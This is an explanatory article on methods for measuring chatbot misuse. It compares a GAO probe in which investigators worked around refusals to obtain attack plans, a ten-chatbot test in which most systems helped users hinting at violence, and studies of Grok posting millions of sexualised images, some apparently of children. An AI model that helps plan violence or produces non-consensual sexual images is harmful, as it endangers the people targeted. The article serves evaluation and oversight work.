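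A developer could instead judge the conversation as a whole. Questions about crowds at public events and about renting a vehicle are each ordinary, but the combination may not be, particularly if the product refused a dangerous request from the same person an hour earlier. Tracking that history would more directly address the weakness GAO exploited than a stricter filter on single messages would, though the company would also have to examine its customers' conversations more closely.

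### Ten chatbots and hints of violence

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, researchers posed as users who showed an interest in violence. The scenarios covered attacks in the United States and Europe, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings.

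The researchers put clues to the purpose of the questions in the prompts, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of online communities that hate women. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped the supposed attacker in more than half of their responses.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Character.AI's chatbot actively encouraged violence seven times. The researchers called it "uniquely unsafe". DeepSeek's chatbot ended its advice on choosing a weapon by cheerfully wishing the user well.

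As in the tests with the girl who hints at skipping meals, many of the questions in this test would be harmless from somebody else, and the chatbot has to connect them with what the user has already revealed. GAO's investigators met refusals first and then worked around them, whereas the March researchers often met no refusal. A chatbot can therefore miss a danger that the user has made fairly plain, or recognise the danger but comply later.

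The March researchers put the same kinds of scenario to every chatbot, so they could compare products, which GAO could not do. They did not check whether the help would have been enough to carry out an attack. For example, giving a campus map to a user who has just expressed an interest in shooting pupils counts as help, though anyone can find one on a school's website. The share of responses that helped therefore shows how well a chatbot detects intent, but is a poor measure of how dangerous the chatbot is.

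The companies responded much as they would to GAO eight months later. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. GAO's investigators tested Google's and OpenAI's chatbots that spring, after the March results came out, and still obtained feasible plans from both. Newer models may have become better at noticing hints, which GAO did not test, but a persistent user could still get such plans from them.

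### Grok's sexualised images

Users often post AI-generated abusive images in public, so researchers can study them in a way that is rarely possible for conversations. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or very little clothing. Grok's account replied with the altered pictures on the site, where the women and everyone else could see them.

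AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, and about 50,000 user requests. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted roughly three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It classified about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted in that period. The sample included about 100 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

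Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval around 65% is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on so few images. If the researchers classified all of them correctly, the interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from an altered picture adds further uncertainty.

Definitions made a much bigger difference. The New York Times studied nine days of Grok's posts and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised pictures of women. The Center used a broader category that also included men and children. Neither figure is a count of victims. An image alone may not show whether the person in it is real, agreed to it, or was already wearing a bikini in the original photograph.

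Elon Musk, whose company xAI (now SpaceXAI) developed Grok, said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. This did not directly contradict the Center's estimate, which was about sexualised images of children, a broader category that includes images without nudity.

#### What changed after the restrictions

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that it would stop the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

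Nine Reuters reporters tested the restrictions by giving Grok's chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asking for sexualised versions. All nine had agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and sometimes that the person would be humiliated by the image. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. xAI answered Reuters with its standard automatic reply, which accuses the traditional media of lying.

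Compliance fell from 82% to 67%, but the samples were small. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time, even assuming that the requests were independent. The test is much clearer evidence that Grok still complied in the separate chatbot after the company had restricted the public account.

Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, but the chatbot continued to make such images in private, and users could share them elsewhere. A researcher who only sampled posts on X would probably have missed the private images, because Grok's public posts would have suggested that the problem was largely over.

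#### What users asked for and what the product allowed

Prompting measures how often a product complies with a given request. Sampling public posts measures how much harmful material people made and chose to publish, which depends on demand as well as safeguards.

A regulator deciding where to act first needs to know both how often an image generator refuses abusive requests and how many abusive images it produces. Suppose one generator refuses 90% of abusive requests and receives a million of them, so it produces 100,000 abusive images. A rival refuses only 10% but receives 10,000 requests, so it produces 9,000. Testers who prompted both products would correctly rate the rival as far less safe, while a count of images would correctly show that the first product had harmed more people.

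A sample of images also leaves out the requests that the product refused. AI Forensics partly filled this gap by collecting public requests as well as images. This still leaves out private requests, and users who expect a refusal may never ask.

Sampling existing posts has an advantage where testing could be a crime, because researchers do not have to ask a product for sexual images of children. They may still come across some and need to follow their country's reporting rules. Reuters avoided a different ethical problem by using only photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, since testing with strangers' photographs would have created the abuse it was trying to measure.

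#### Regulators and courts

The pictures led to official action within weeks. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under EU rules for online platforms on 26 January. California's attorney general wrote to xAI on 16 January demanding that it stop creating and distributing such material. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued xAI over sexualised pictures that she says Grok made of her.

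These cases need different evidence. A regulator asking whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service can use an estimate of millions of images, because the duty concerns the service as a whole. St. Clair has to prove what happened to her, so a few pictures, with their dates and the requests that produced them, are more useful to her than a sample of 20,000. Reuters' test is most useful for checking what the company said about its fixes, since Reuters used the product after the company had announced them.

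### Comparing the three designs

GAO's investigators pursued one goal with each product until they succeeded. The March researchers tested ten chatbots with a planned set of scenarios, and Reuters used a similar approach for images. The studies of Grok's posts sampled what real users had produced.

| Design | What it can establish about misuse | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| One persistent attempt, with expert checks | That a determined user can get usable help from the product | How often others would succeed, or which product is safest |
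| The same scenarios put to several products | Which products comply more often with those requests | Whether the help would work, or how many real users ask for it |
| A random sample of public output | How much harmful material users published, and roughly of what kind | How often the product refused, or what users made in private |

For a harm as severe as a bombing, the first design is the best place to start, because even one usable plan is a serious failure. But experts have to check the output, so few teams can repeat the test often. Once a company says it has fixed the weakness, a planned set of scenarios is easier to rerun and can include legitimate requests.

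Sampling revealed so much about Grok because the abuse happened in public. People who plan violence with a chatbot do it in private conversations, which only the company can sample. An outside team can show that a chatbot will help someone plan violence, but it can't tell how many people have asked for that help without the company's records.
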